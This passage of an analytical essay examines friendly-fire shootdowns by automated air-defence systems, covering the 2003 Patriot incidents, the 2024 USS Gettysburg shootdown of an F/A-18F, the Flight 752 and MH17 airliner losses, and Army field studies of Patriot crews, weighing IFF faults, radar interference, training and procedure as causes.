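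Dhahran fits Ding's lifecycle theory well, because the developers misjudged how crews would use the system and knew about the fault before the strike. It also fits Parnas's expectation that serious errors appear when a system first operates under new conditions. The Israeli recordings are evidence against Ding's argument that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the accident, since commanders with the same equipment but different habits found the problem. High-reliability theory would predict that difference. Normal accident theory explains one part of the case, the unexpected effect of combining a correct new routine with old code.

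The evidence from *Vincennes* is more mixed. Jaffe's account supports lifecycle theory. The stray IFF reply is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow described, as is the reused track number if Dotterway is right about its effect. Events aboard *Sides* give some support to high-reliability theory. Crew members there recognised the aircraft as a regular passenger flight, and the captain judged it was not a threat. But the airliner was not flying towards *Sides*, so the ship's captain had an easier decision.

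## Investigations of the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

In 2003, twelve years after a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, Patriot crews again faced Iraqi missiles, with newer software and a new interceptor. In March and April, batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

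The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

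The Board published only a summary of its findings, and the full report is classified. The most detailed public inquiry is British and covers only the first shootdown. The record of the other two incidents consists of brief official statements, articles by an Army psychologist and news reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources.

### The RAF Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

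The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The software had classified the object as one based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

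The RAF board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might miss a weapon unknown to intelligence officers, but broad criteria create a serious risk of shooting down friendly aircraft when many are in the area.

The Tornado should have identified itself by answering Patriot's IFF challenge. Ground staff had checked its encrypted Mode 4 system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit warning did not show. Procedures existed for an aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could not use them without knowing about the fault.

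The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The poor connection may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But having the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled every mode.

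The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on false alarms.

American and British investigators shared their evidence but emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder alongside Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training, the battery's isolation, and flight routes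 planned without regard to the positions of Patriot batteries. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will fail again and the other factors explain why one failure led to a shootdown.

### The F-16 and the Patriot battery

According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 two days after the Tornado shootdown. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar.

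Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military historian Benjamin Lambeth, who says many allied pilots thought Patriot was a greater danger to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. The Tornado shootdown may have made the F-16 incident more likely by giving pilots reason to be nervous about Patriot.

In this incident, unlike the two shootdowns, the pilot mistakenly attacked the battery. The Defense Science Board's summary does not establish whether Patriot had labelled the F-16 as a missile or was only tracking it. The incident is better evidence that pilots and battery crews had too little information about each other than that Patriot's software misidentified aircraft.

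### The Navy F/A-18C

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18C fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* after a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its battalion's command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target.

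The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found the agreement made all three crews "increasingly confident". Two interceptors then destroyed the fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In *Blue On Blue*, Robert Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had spent time with the second battery before the shootdown, cited unnamed Army sources who said that the symbol looked more credible than earlier false tracks. Several batteries seemed to be tracking the missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery itself. The crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

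A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. The second F/A-18C had also turned into a missile symbol on its screen, but the battery did not fire. Riggs's sources said that officers there examined the flight data despite orders to launch. This supports the view that a check could have saved White, but it does not show that the southern crew was better trained, because that crew was farther from the apparent danger.

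### Why the new safeguard failed

After the Tornado shootdown, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby to guard against another mistake. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who later led the Army's research on Patriot crews, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

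When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the software fired as soon as the first launcher was available. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

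The precaution added a delay but no separate decision to fire, so the crews could not make a launcher ready without also allowing it to fire. Once the interceptors were in flight, someone could still have destroyed them, but only by realising within seconds that the target was friendly.

According to The Washington Post, Central Command's summary found instead that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts may differ only because one describes the order's effect and the other its intention. Riggs's sources, like Hawley, described an order to make the launchers ready, so Hawley is probably right about the wording.

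Investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but decided against disciplinary action. Central Command's public summary did not identify the procedures, so it is hard to judge how much the violations mattered.

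### How nearby radars can create a false missile

None of the public findings fully explains why two batteries mistook a fighter for a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference from radars. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how such interference could arise when two similar radars track the same aircraft. Postol had already criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 war.

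A radar measures distance by timing an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. This works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse. When a second radar illuminates the same aircraft, some of its pulse can also bounce towards the first radar. If it arrives slightly late, the first radar may register a false object, which Postol calls a ghost, farther away in the same direction.

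In his formula, the ghost appears farther away than the aircraft by:

(c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, Δt is the difference between the times the radars send their pulses, and ΔR is the difference between the two path lengths. If the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late in total, the ghost appears 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s / 2, or 15 kilometres, beyond the aircraft.

The ghost can also seem to move differently from the aircraft. Suppose a jet flies directly away from the radar at 250 metres per second and a constant height of 9 kilometres, and the ghost stays 15 kilometres beyond it. When the jet is 10 kilometres away along the ground, the ghost appears at a height of about 19.0 kilometres. Ten seconds later it appears at 17.8 kilometres. The ghost therefore appears to descend at about 130 metres per second and travel at about 375 metres per second, 1.5 times the jet's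 speed.

In practice the delay would change as the jet moved, which could make the ghost's path faster or steeper. Postol's example used a jet at 85 per cent of the speed of sound and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. For certain heights and distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely matched those of a short-range ballistic missile.

This mechanism would also explain why the two batteries agreed. Their radars may have been responding to the same aircraft and interfering with each other, so their reports may not have been independent even though each battery had its own radar. Explaining the crash requires a further step, because there is nothing to hit at a ghost's position. The aircraft lies in the same direction as its ghost, so an interceptor launched towards the ghost might have passed close enough to the aircraft to home in on it.

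Postol's title rightly calls his explanation a guess. Hawley's account supports interference as the general cause but not this particular geometry. A recording might have shown whether Postol was right, but Riggs's sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the friendly-fire incidents had happened.

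### How many mistakes, and out of how many

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements, or 25 per cent. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 per cent. Both totals include the nine Iraqi missiles and the two aircraft that Patriot shot down. Ding also includes the F-16, although the Patriot battery in that incident did not fire. Hawley's figure is therefore the better measure of how often crews engaged the wrong target. Crews could fire more than one interceptor at a target, as they did at the F/A-18C, so the number of engagements is not the number of interceptors fired.

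Neither percentage is precise. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, assuming the events were independent.

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly-fire incidents per engagement | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5% to 57% |
| Shootdowns per engagement | 2 of 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
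| Shootdowns per coalition flight | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

The real uncertainty is greater because the events were not fully independent. The batteries used similar software, and some units changed their procedures after the first shootdown.

The share of engagements that were friendly fire also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If crews had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and shot down the same two aircraft, the share would have fallen from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent, though friendly pilots would have been in just as much danger. The number of shootdowns per flight is a better measure of that danger, but many flights may never have come near a Patriot battery.

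The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two accidents.

Such errors also make alarms less trustworthy, even when they are rare. With nine real missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, software that mistook one flight in about 4,600 for a missile would report as many false missiles as real ones. About half of its missile reports would then be wrong, even though it classified almost every aircraft correctly.

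Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, but nobody has published how many of these came from real aircraft or how often crews rejected them. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell what share of dangerous errors led to the two shootdowns.

The number of Iraqi missile launches helps to measure how well Patriot defended an area, not how well it recognised friendly aircraft. According to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information found 23 launches in an Army report and used them to dispute the Army's claim of a perfect record. But a Central Command spokeswoman said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews had deliberately not fired at six missiles because of where they were expected to land.

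### An unforeseeable combination

Normal accident theory, which attributes accidents to unplanned interactions between parts of a complex system, best fits the final step of the F/A-18C shootdown. Automatic mode, launchers on standby and an order to get ready were each unlikely to cause an accident alone, but together they produced a launch that the officer apparently did not intend. Coincidence also contributed to the Tornado shootdown, since the aircraft's hidden IFF fault occurred near a battery that was waiting for its communications equipment.

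Many of the dangers were foreseeable. Patriot had produced a "flurry" of false targets early in the 1991 war, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. Riggs saw false missiles on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and once heard a contractor shout "Don't shoot!" when a crew nearly fired at a Navy F-18.

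A Patriot unit in Jordan had similar trouble with false tracks before the war, although the combination on 2 April may have been new. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper, found that units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had not shared information about such anomalies.

### Weaknesses in IFF

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown the problem. It was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support for a lasting fix.

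This explanation best fits the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the aircraft's classification as a missile and the engagement. But Ding overstates the case when he says that problems with Patriot's interpretation of IFF signals were central to all three incidents. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working when it challenged the Tornado, and the fault was probably in the aircraft.

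Better IFF would have helped less with the F/A-18C if the missile on the screen was a ghost, or false radar track. A ghost has no transponder, so the software could receive a perfect reply from the fighter and still treat the ghost beyond it as a separate object that had not replied. Riggs's sources said the radars were clearly showing friendly aircraft in the area at the time.

### Training and isolation

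The Army's board blamed training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. According to Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article, the board considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army information paper found that few soldiers understood the set-up data or how it affected the system's operation in combat.

Training is a plausible factor in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not practised recognising false alarms, and the officer in the F/A-18C case apparently did not consider the consequences of his order. But trainers could not properly teach soldiers to recognise the new false tracks, because the contractor's trainer could not reproduce them on the system. According to Riggs's sources, the same battery saw 15 missiles at once the day after the F/A-18C shootdown and held its fire because its officers no longer trusted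 the display.

Even an expert crew needs information and time. Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how a system chooses targets, know the wider situation and can question its decisions. Training could have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meet the first condition, but it could not have replaced their missing communications equipment or given them more than a minute to decide.

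The Defense Science Board found that this isolation was part of a wider problem. People tended to assume Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft routinely shared and correlated their tracks, but the necessary links and software were "simply not there". Their absence is also the best available explanation for the F-16 incident, since a pilot with a reliable map of friendly batteries would have had less reason to fire.

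### Decisions made during procurement

Hawley and Ding trace the accidents to Patriot's development. In 2011, Hawley described an Army laboratory team that used the term "undisciplined automation" for the habit of automating every possible function and leaving operators to supervise the result. In Hawley's view, automatic mode gave crews too few points at which they could influence an engagement. Ding blames the developers' use of the waterfall method, in which users give feedback late.

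There is evidence that the Army accepted known problems. Ding cites a 1983 finding by government auditors that the Army had proceeded with Patriot production although tests had revealed major faults. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the new PAC-3 interceptor had been through only four operational tests before the 2003 war. Two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Those results measure interception, not whether crews could recognise a false missile among hundreds of aircraft, and a test with only one radar could not have produced the interference Postol describes.

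Procurement helps explain why both crews had to rely so heavily on the software. It fits the overly broad missile criteria in the Tornado shootdown particularly well, because a crew with one minute to act could not redesign them. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the F/A-18C shootdown, because units in the field, not the contractor, chose to use standby as a safety measure, and commanders could have circulated the warnings from Jordan without changing any software.

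### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added more. He wanted every aircraft to pass an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and every kind of IFF failure to trigger a cockpit warning. These measures address the hidden fault in the Tornado. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

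The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving Patriot operators more control. A corridor can protect an aircraft with a broken transponder only if the pilot stays inside the corridor and the batteries have the correct route. The Board also wanted changes to the displays, software and training, because it expected future wars to involve simultaneous attacks by missiles and aircraft.

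The Army replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which lets launchers stay ready but requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. The standby procedure had combined the decisions to ready the launchers and to fire. Weapon Safe does not correct false tracks, so a crew that trusts the display may still approve firing on one.

Training changed less. Units could buy extra stand-alone training equipment, but Hawley reported in 2011 that the Army had done little to reorganise its courses around the expertise crews needed. The Pentagon's testing director had recently found that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

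New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* examined the more recent loss of three American F-15s but did not settle whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery shot them down. Until investigators establish who fired, the case cannot be used to judge whether the changes made after 2003 were sufficient.

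## The USS Gettysburg investigation and accidents with failed links

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was almost cut off from other units. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was much better connected, with Link 16, CEC equipment and the newest form of IFF, but on 22 December 2024 it shot down a US Navy F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived.

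The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025 but blacked out many of its conclusions, according to Marine Corps Times. The investigators held the captain responsible for wrongly deciding to fire and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also described faults in all three systems that should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

### The night of the shootdown

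The cruiser *Gettysburg* belonged to a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to defend shipping against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. *Gettysburg* commanded the group's missile defence, while officers aboard *Truman* controlled the fighters. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation, argues that this split made joint training and clear procedures essential.

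*Gettysburg* had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group was cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser also took no part in planning the group's first strike on Houthi targets, on 21 December. Shukla reports that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other.

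The table combines timelines from Shukla and Marine Corps Times. Local time was three hours ahead of GMT, so the shootdown took place early on 22 December.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off from *Truman* to defend the group. Their data links work. |
| 17:11 | An E-2D, an aircraft with a large search radar, takes off and starts a CEC network. |
| 18:15 | *Gettysburg* reports that it has lost Link 16. The link returns just after 21:00. |
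| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. The E-2D tracks eight more incoming threats. |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile. |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft land. Some defending fighters, the tankers and the E-2D are still in the air. |
| 23:23 | *Gettysburg* detects two approaching tracks. |
| 23:24–23:25 | The ship announces an engagement and fires at the first track. |
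| About 40 seconds later | The ship fires at the second track. |
| 23:25–23:30 | Reports of possible friendly fire spread, but for almost five minutes the group's duty officer gives no order to stop. |

The two tracks were F/A-18Fs returning to the carrier after refuelling other aircraft. The first was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind, or about one minute at that speed.

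The first crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then another launch. They accelerated, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

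The crew in the ship's combat information centre, which monitors the air picture, had changed shifts just before the engagement. The main radar's coverage had been reduced because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the E-2D's radar had developed a fault. Observers aboard *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still approaching looked like a threat.

### Three systems that should have identified the jets

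The most direct check was Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that replaced Mode 4. The second was Link 16, over which each fighter broadcasts its position and identity in a PPLI (precise participant location and identification) message. The third was CEC, which provided shared tracks.

The Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before *Gettysburg* fired, so it cannot explain the shootdown by itself. But investigators found that the link had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had dropped out many times. They listed a separate problem with PPLI messages, which identify friendly aircraft. A link can therefore appear to be working while these messages are missing.

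The IFF faults were more varied. Crew members quoted in the report described old IFF data that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, tracks that spiralled, and IFF data that did not correlate with CEC. Each fault could mislead an operator differently:

- **Old data.** At 300 knots a jet covers about 4.6 kilometres in 30 seconds. A reply that is 30 seconds old therefore appears 4.6 kilometres behind the aircraft, where it may look like a different object.
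- **Missing replies.** The screen looks the same whether the aircraft did not answer or the ship failed to display its answer.
- **Failed correlation.** The ship may have received a valid reply, but the software has not attached it to the track that the crew is considering as a target.

Aboard *Vincennes* in 1988, a crew member attached a military IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, whereas on *Gettysburg* the software may have failed to attach a friendly reply to the right one. In both cases, the radio equipment could have been working perfectly while the crew misidentified the aircraft.

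Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected the ship's ability to work with other units, including identification, shared tracking, network management and weapons coordination.

One detail also suggests that the fault lay on the ship's side. Marine Corps Times reported that at 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on a contact that the group had treated as a missile. At least one display in the group therefore seems to have had the correct identity while *Gettysburg* was shooting. This would be unlikely if the jets had been sending nothing, although someone on the carrier could have entered the friendly label by hand.

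### A former captain's account of the software

Retired Captain Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that the identification part of Aegis arrived on the ship with faults the Navy had not told the crew about. According to him, three kinds of message could get stuck in the program: Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar signals.

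If Eyer is right, IFF replies, PPLI messages and reports from the electronic-warfare operator all passed through one faulty program. An officer who saw none of them would have thought that three separate checks agreed, when a single fault could have blocked all three.

Eyer also described a safeguard in Aegis, which automatically challenges a target before a shot and will not fire if the target has given a valid Mode 5 reply. But this protects a friendly aircraft only if its reply reaches the part of the software that controls the missiles. The same fault that makes a friendly jet look unknown can also disable this safeguard.

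Eyer's account needs caution because he wrote it months before the Navy released its findings and relied on people he did not name. He wrote that CEC was down that night, but Shukla's timeline has the E-2D starting a CEC network at 17:11. These could both be true if the network was running but *Gettysburg* was not using it properly. Eyer also passed on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but a message stuck in the cruiser's own computer would have looked the same from the ship.

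The official record supports part of his explanation. A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF interoperability problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet, according to The War Zone. The record does not confirm that the Navy knew about these faults before the shootdown and failed to warn the crew.

### Whether the crew could have known which displays to distrust

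The crew had plenty of evidence that IFF was unreliable. Shukla found that the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, IFF failed and the crew reset it five times. They did not report these failures to the strike group, although its standing orders required fully working IFF.

The reporting rules may have contributed to this. A Navy publication that Shukla quotes defines a reportable fault, or "casualty", partly by whether the ship can correct it within 48 hours. Each reset apparently restored the system temporarily, so the crew could have regarded each failure as solved, even though the pattern of failures was serious.

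The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over at the shift change did not know about the IFF malfunction. The investigation described their "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which an outgoing operator could have corrected.

An operator who knows that IFF sometimes fails cannot tell whether it has failed for a particular aircraft, but can treat a missing reply as weaker evidence of a threat. In an invented example, ten friendly aircraft approach for every enemy missile, and working equipment misses one friendly reply in 100. On average, 0.1 friendly aircraft and one missile will show no reply, so an object without a reply is a missile about 91 per cent of the time (1/1.1). If the equipment instead misses one reply in five, two friendly aircraft and one missile will show no reply, and the probability that such an object is a missile falls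 to 33 per cent. A crew unaware of the fault can therefore reason soundly and still be far too confident in its identification.

An experienced crew could also have looked for signs of a fault that did not depend on IFF. If several aircraft that had been showing friendly replies lost them at the same time, a fault in the ship's equipment would be more likely than several broken transponders. The crew could also have asked the carrier by voice which aircraft were still waiting to land. This would have been the best check available because it did not rely on the doubtful displays.

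The crew could therefore have known that a missing reply was weak evidence, but probably could not have told from the screen which fault had caused it. When operators cannot see why a reply is missing, they need a simple rule, such as asking the carrier about every unidentified track on a landing path while IFF is unreliable. Shukla similarly argues that the group should have tightened its procedures once it knew about the faults.

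### The Navy's summary and the technical findings

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three contributing factors and leaves out the equipment. The factors are too little training with the strike group, too little "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means crew members speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

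The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, but also lists an IFF malfunction among the reasons that the jets appeared as unknown. Both statements can be true, since a software fault is arguably not a mechanical failure, but readers of the summary could easily conclude that the equipment had worked. The investigators cited the "deficient condition" of the ship's systems in explaining why the captain's decision was wrong.

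They concentrated on people because the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This argument is strong for the group as a whole, since the approach controllers were already in contact with the first jet and any of several officers could have passed that on. It is weaker for the people in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, who had less than two minutes between detecting the tracks and firing. They could have asked for the information, but they would first have needed a reason to doubt their displays.

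Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation. He said that the faults in IFF and PPLI could lead the ship to misidentify aircraft, and that its operators were also not trained or proficient enough.

Comparison with other ships gives some support to the Navy's emphasis on people. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the IFF problem was widespread, but only *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet. High-reliability theorists would attribute the difference to its crew's lack of practice with the group. The comparison would be much stronger if the Navy had published how often IFF failed on each ship and how many friendly aircraft flew near it. *Gettysburg*, with 11 faults a day, may have had worse equipment as well as less training.

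Other forces also misidentified aircraft while using different equipment. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea and missed because of a technical fault. German warships do not use Aegis, so fixing Aegis would not solve the wider problem of identifying friendly aircraft during an attack.

In its response, the Navy treated software as part of the problem. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The spending shows that officials considered the faults dangerous enough to correct quickly, but because it covered Aegis faults in general, it does not indicate how much the Navy thought software had contributed to this accident.

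### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

The strike group worked under "command by negation", which let *Gettysburg* fire unless a superior stopped it. Once the ship announced an engagement, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's commander, could have told it to break off, hold fire or cease fire, but gave none of these orders for almost five minutes.

During that time someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. There was a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it to prevent the shootdown.

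A faster order would have achieved less than the length of the delay may suggest. The second missile left about 40 seconds after the first, so an order after one minute would not have prevented either launch. It might still have saved an aircraft if the crew could have destroyed or diverted the missile in flight. After that, the delay mattered mainly for the third friendly aircraft, which the cruiser had also targeted.

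The investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. That would have required someone on the carrier to hear the first announcement, match the cruiser's track number to a friendly jet and give a clear order, all within 40 seconds. Bode and Watts make the same objection to vetoes over automatic weapons, but here supervision by veto failed even though humans controlled the weapon throughout.

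### Launchers without a network

Faulty links contributed to the *Gettysburg* shootdown, but two airliner shootdowns are evidence against the idea that it would be safer for each launcher to rely on its own sensors.

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles and can be used without other units.

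Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published its explanation in 2021. The crew had moved the vehicle without properly realigning it with north, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's main airport but appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission.

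At a range of 20 kilometres, a bearing error of 107 degrees places an aircraft about 32 kilometres from its true position (2 × 20 × sin 53.5°). Comparison with almost any other radar, which would have shown nothing where the operator saw a target, would have exposed the error. A working connection would also have given the command centre a chance to recognise the airliner or refuse permission to fire.

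This explanation comes from the state responsible for the shootdown. A Canadian government forensic team, which also reported in 2021, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but criticised Iran for giving too little evidence and for leaving its airspace open to airliners. If Iran's account is correct, the failed link removed a chance to catch an error that began with the launcher.

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 is a less certain example. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Dutch-led investigators traced the missile to a launch vehicle from a Russian brigade, though Russia denies involvement. That type of vehicle has its own radar and can fire alone, but it normally works with a separate search radar and a command post, which give its crew a much wider view. Mistaken identification is a plausible explanation,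 but there is no public record of what the crew saw on their screens.

Cutting a link protects a crew from other units' errors, but it also removes information the crew could use to correct its own. The crew of *Gettysburg* could have benefited from both the protection and the information, since voice contact with the carrier would have given them a way to check the data on their screens.

### Kuwait and Bahrain in 2026

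The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in 2026 may eventually provide more evidence about these risks. Press reports attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter, but a Patriot battery remains a possibility. Software could have contributed in either case, for example by misidentifying the F-15Es to the pilot or the battery. Without a published investigation or recorded data, nobody outside the governments involved can tell whether it did.

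Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) claims that IBCS would probably have prevented the incident. This is an opinion, and its plausibility depends heavily on who fired. A ground-based network could have stopped a fighter pilot only if its air picture had reached the pilot or a controller in time. It might have helped a Patriot battery more directly, but the *Gettysburg* case shows that a networked crew may not receive the correct identity.

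The explosion of a Patriot interceptor in Bahrain the same year supports even fewer conclusions, because its cause is unsettled. A defective part or a wrong guidance command can make an interceptor explode in the wrong place. An interceptor can also explode over a populated area because it has hit a low-flying target there. Only some of these causes would involve the software, and investigators would need the missile's debris and the battery's recordings to tell them apart.

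## Field studies of air-defence crews

Field researchers study crews on ordinary days, so they can describe habits that existed long before an accident, whereas investigators reconstruct a few minutes of one crew's work. The US Army Research Laboratory began a field study of Patriot crews in 2004, after the friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

The study began with a question from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. According to Hawley, Vane asked how crews could become vigilant at the right time when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried that operators trusted the automation completely and did not take in what their screens showed.

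*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the laboratory's staff spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watching Patriot training and operations. Their two main recommendations to Vane, in October, were that the Army redefine the operators' role so that people really oversaw the system, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required.

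Army training manuals contained many pages of detailed tasks and standards, but when researchers observed crews in their units, much of the training looked to them like "free play", in which crews worked through a simulated battle without an expert watching closely and correcting them. A soldier could pass every separate task and still not know how to fight the air battle as a whole.
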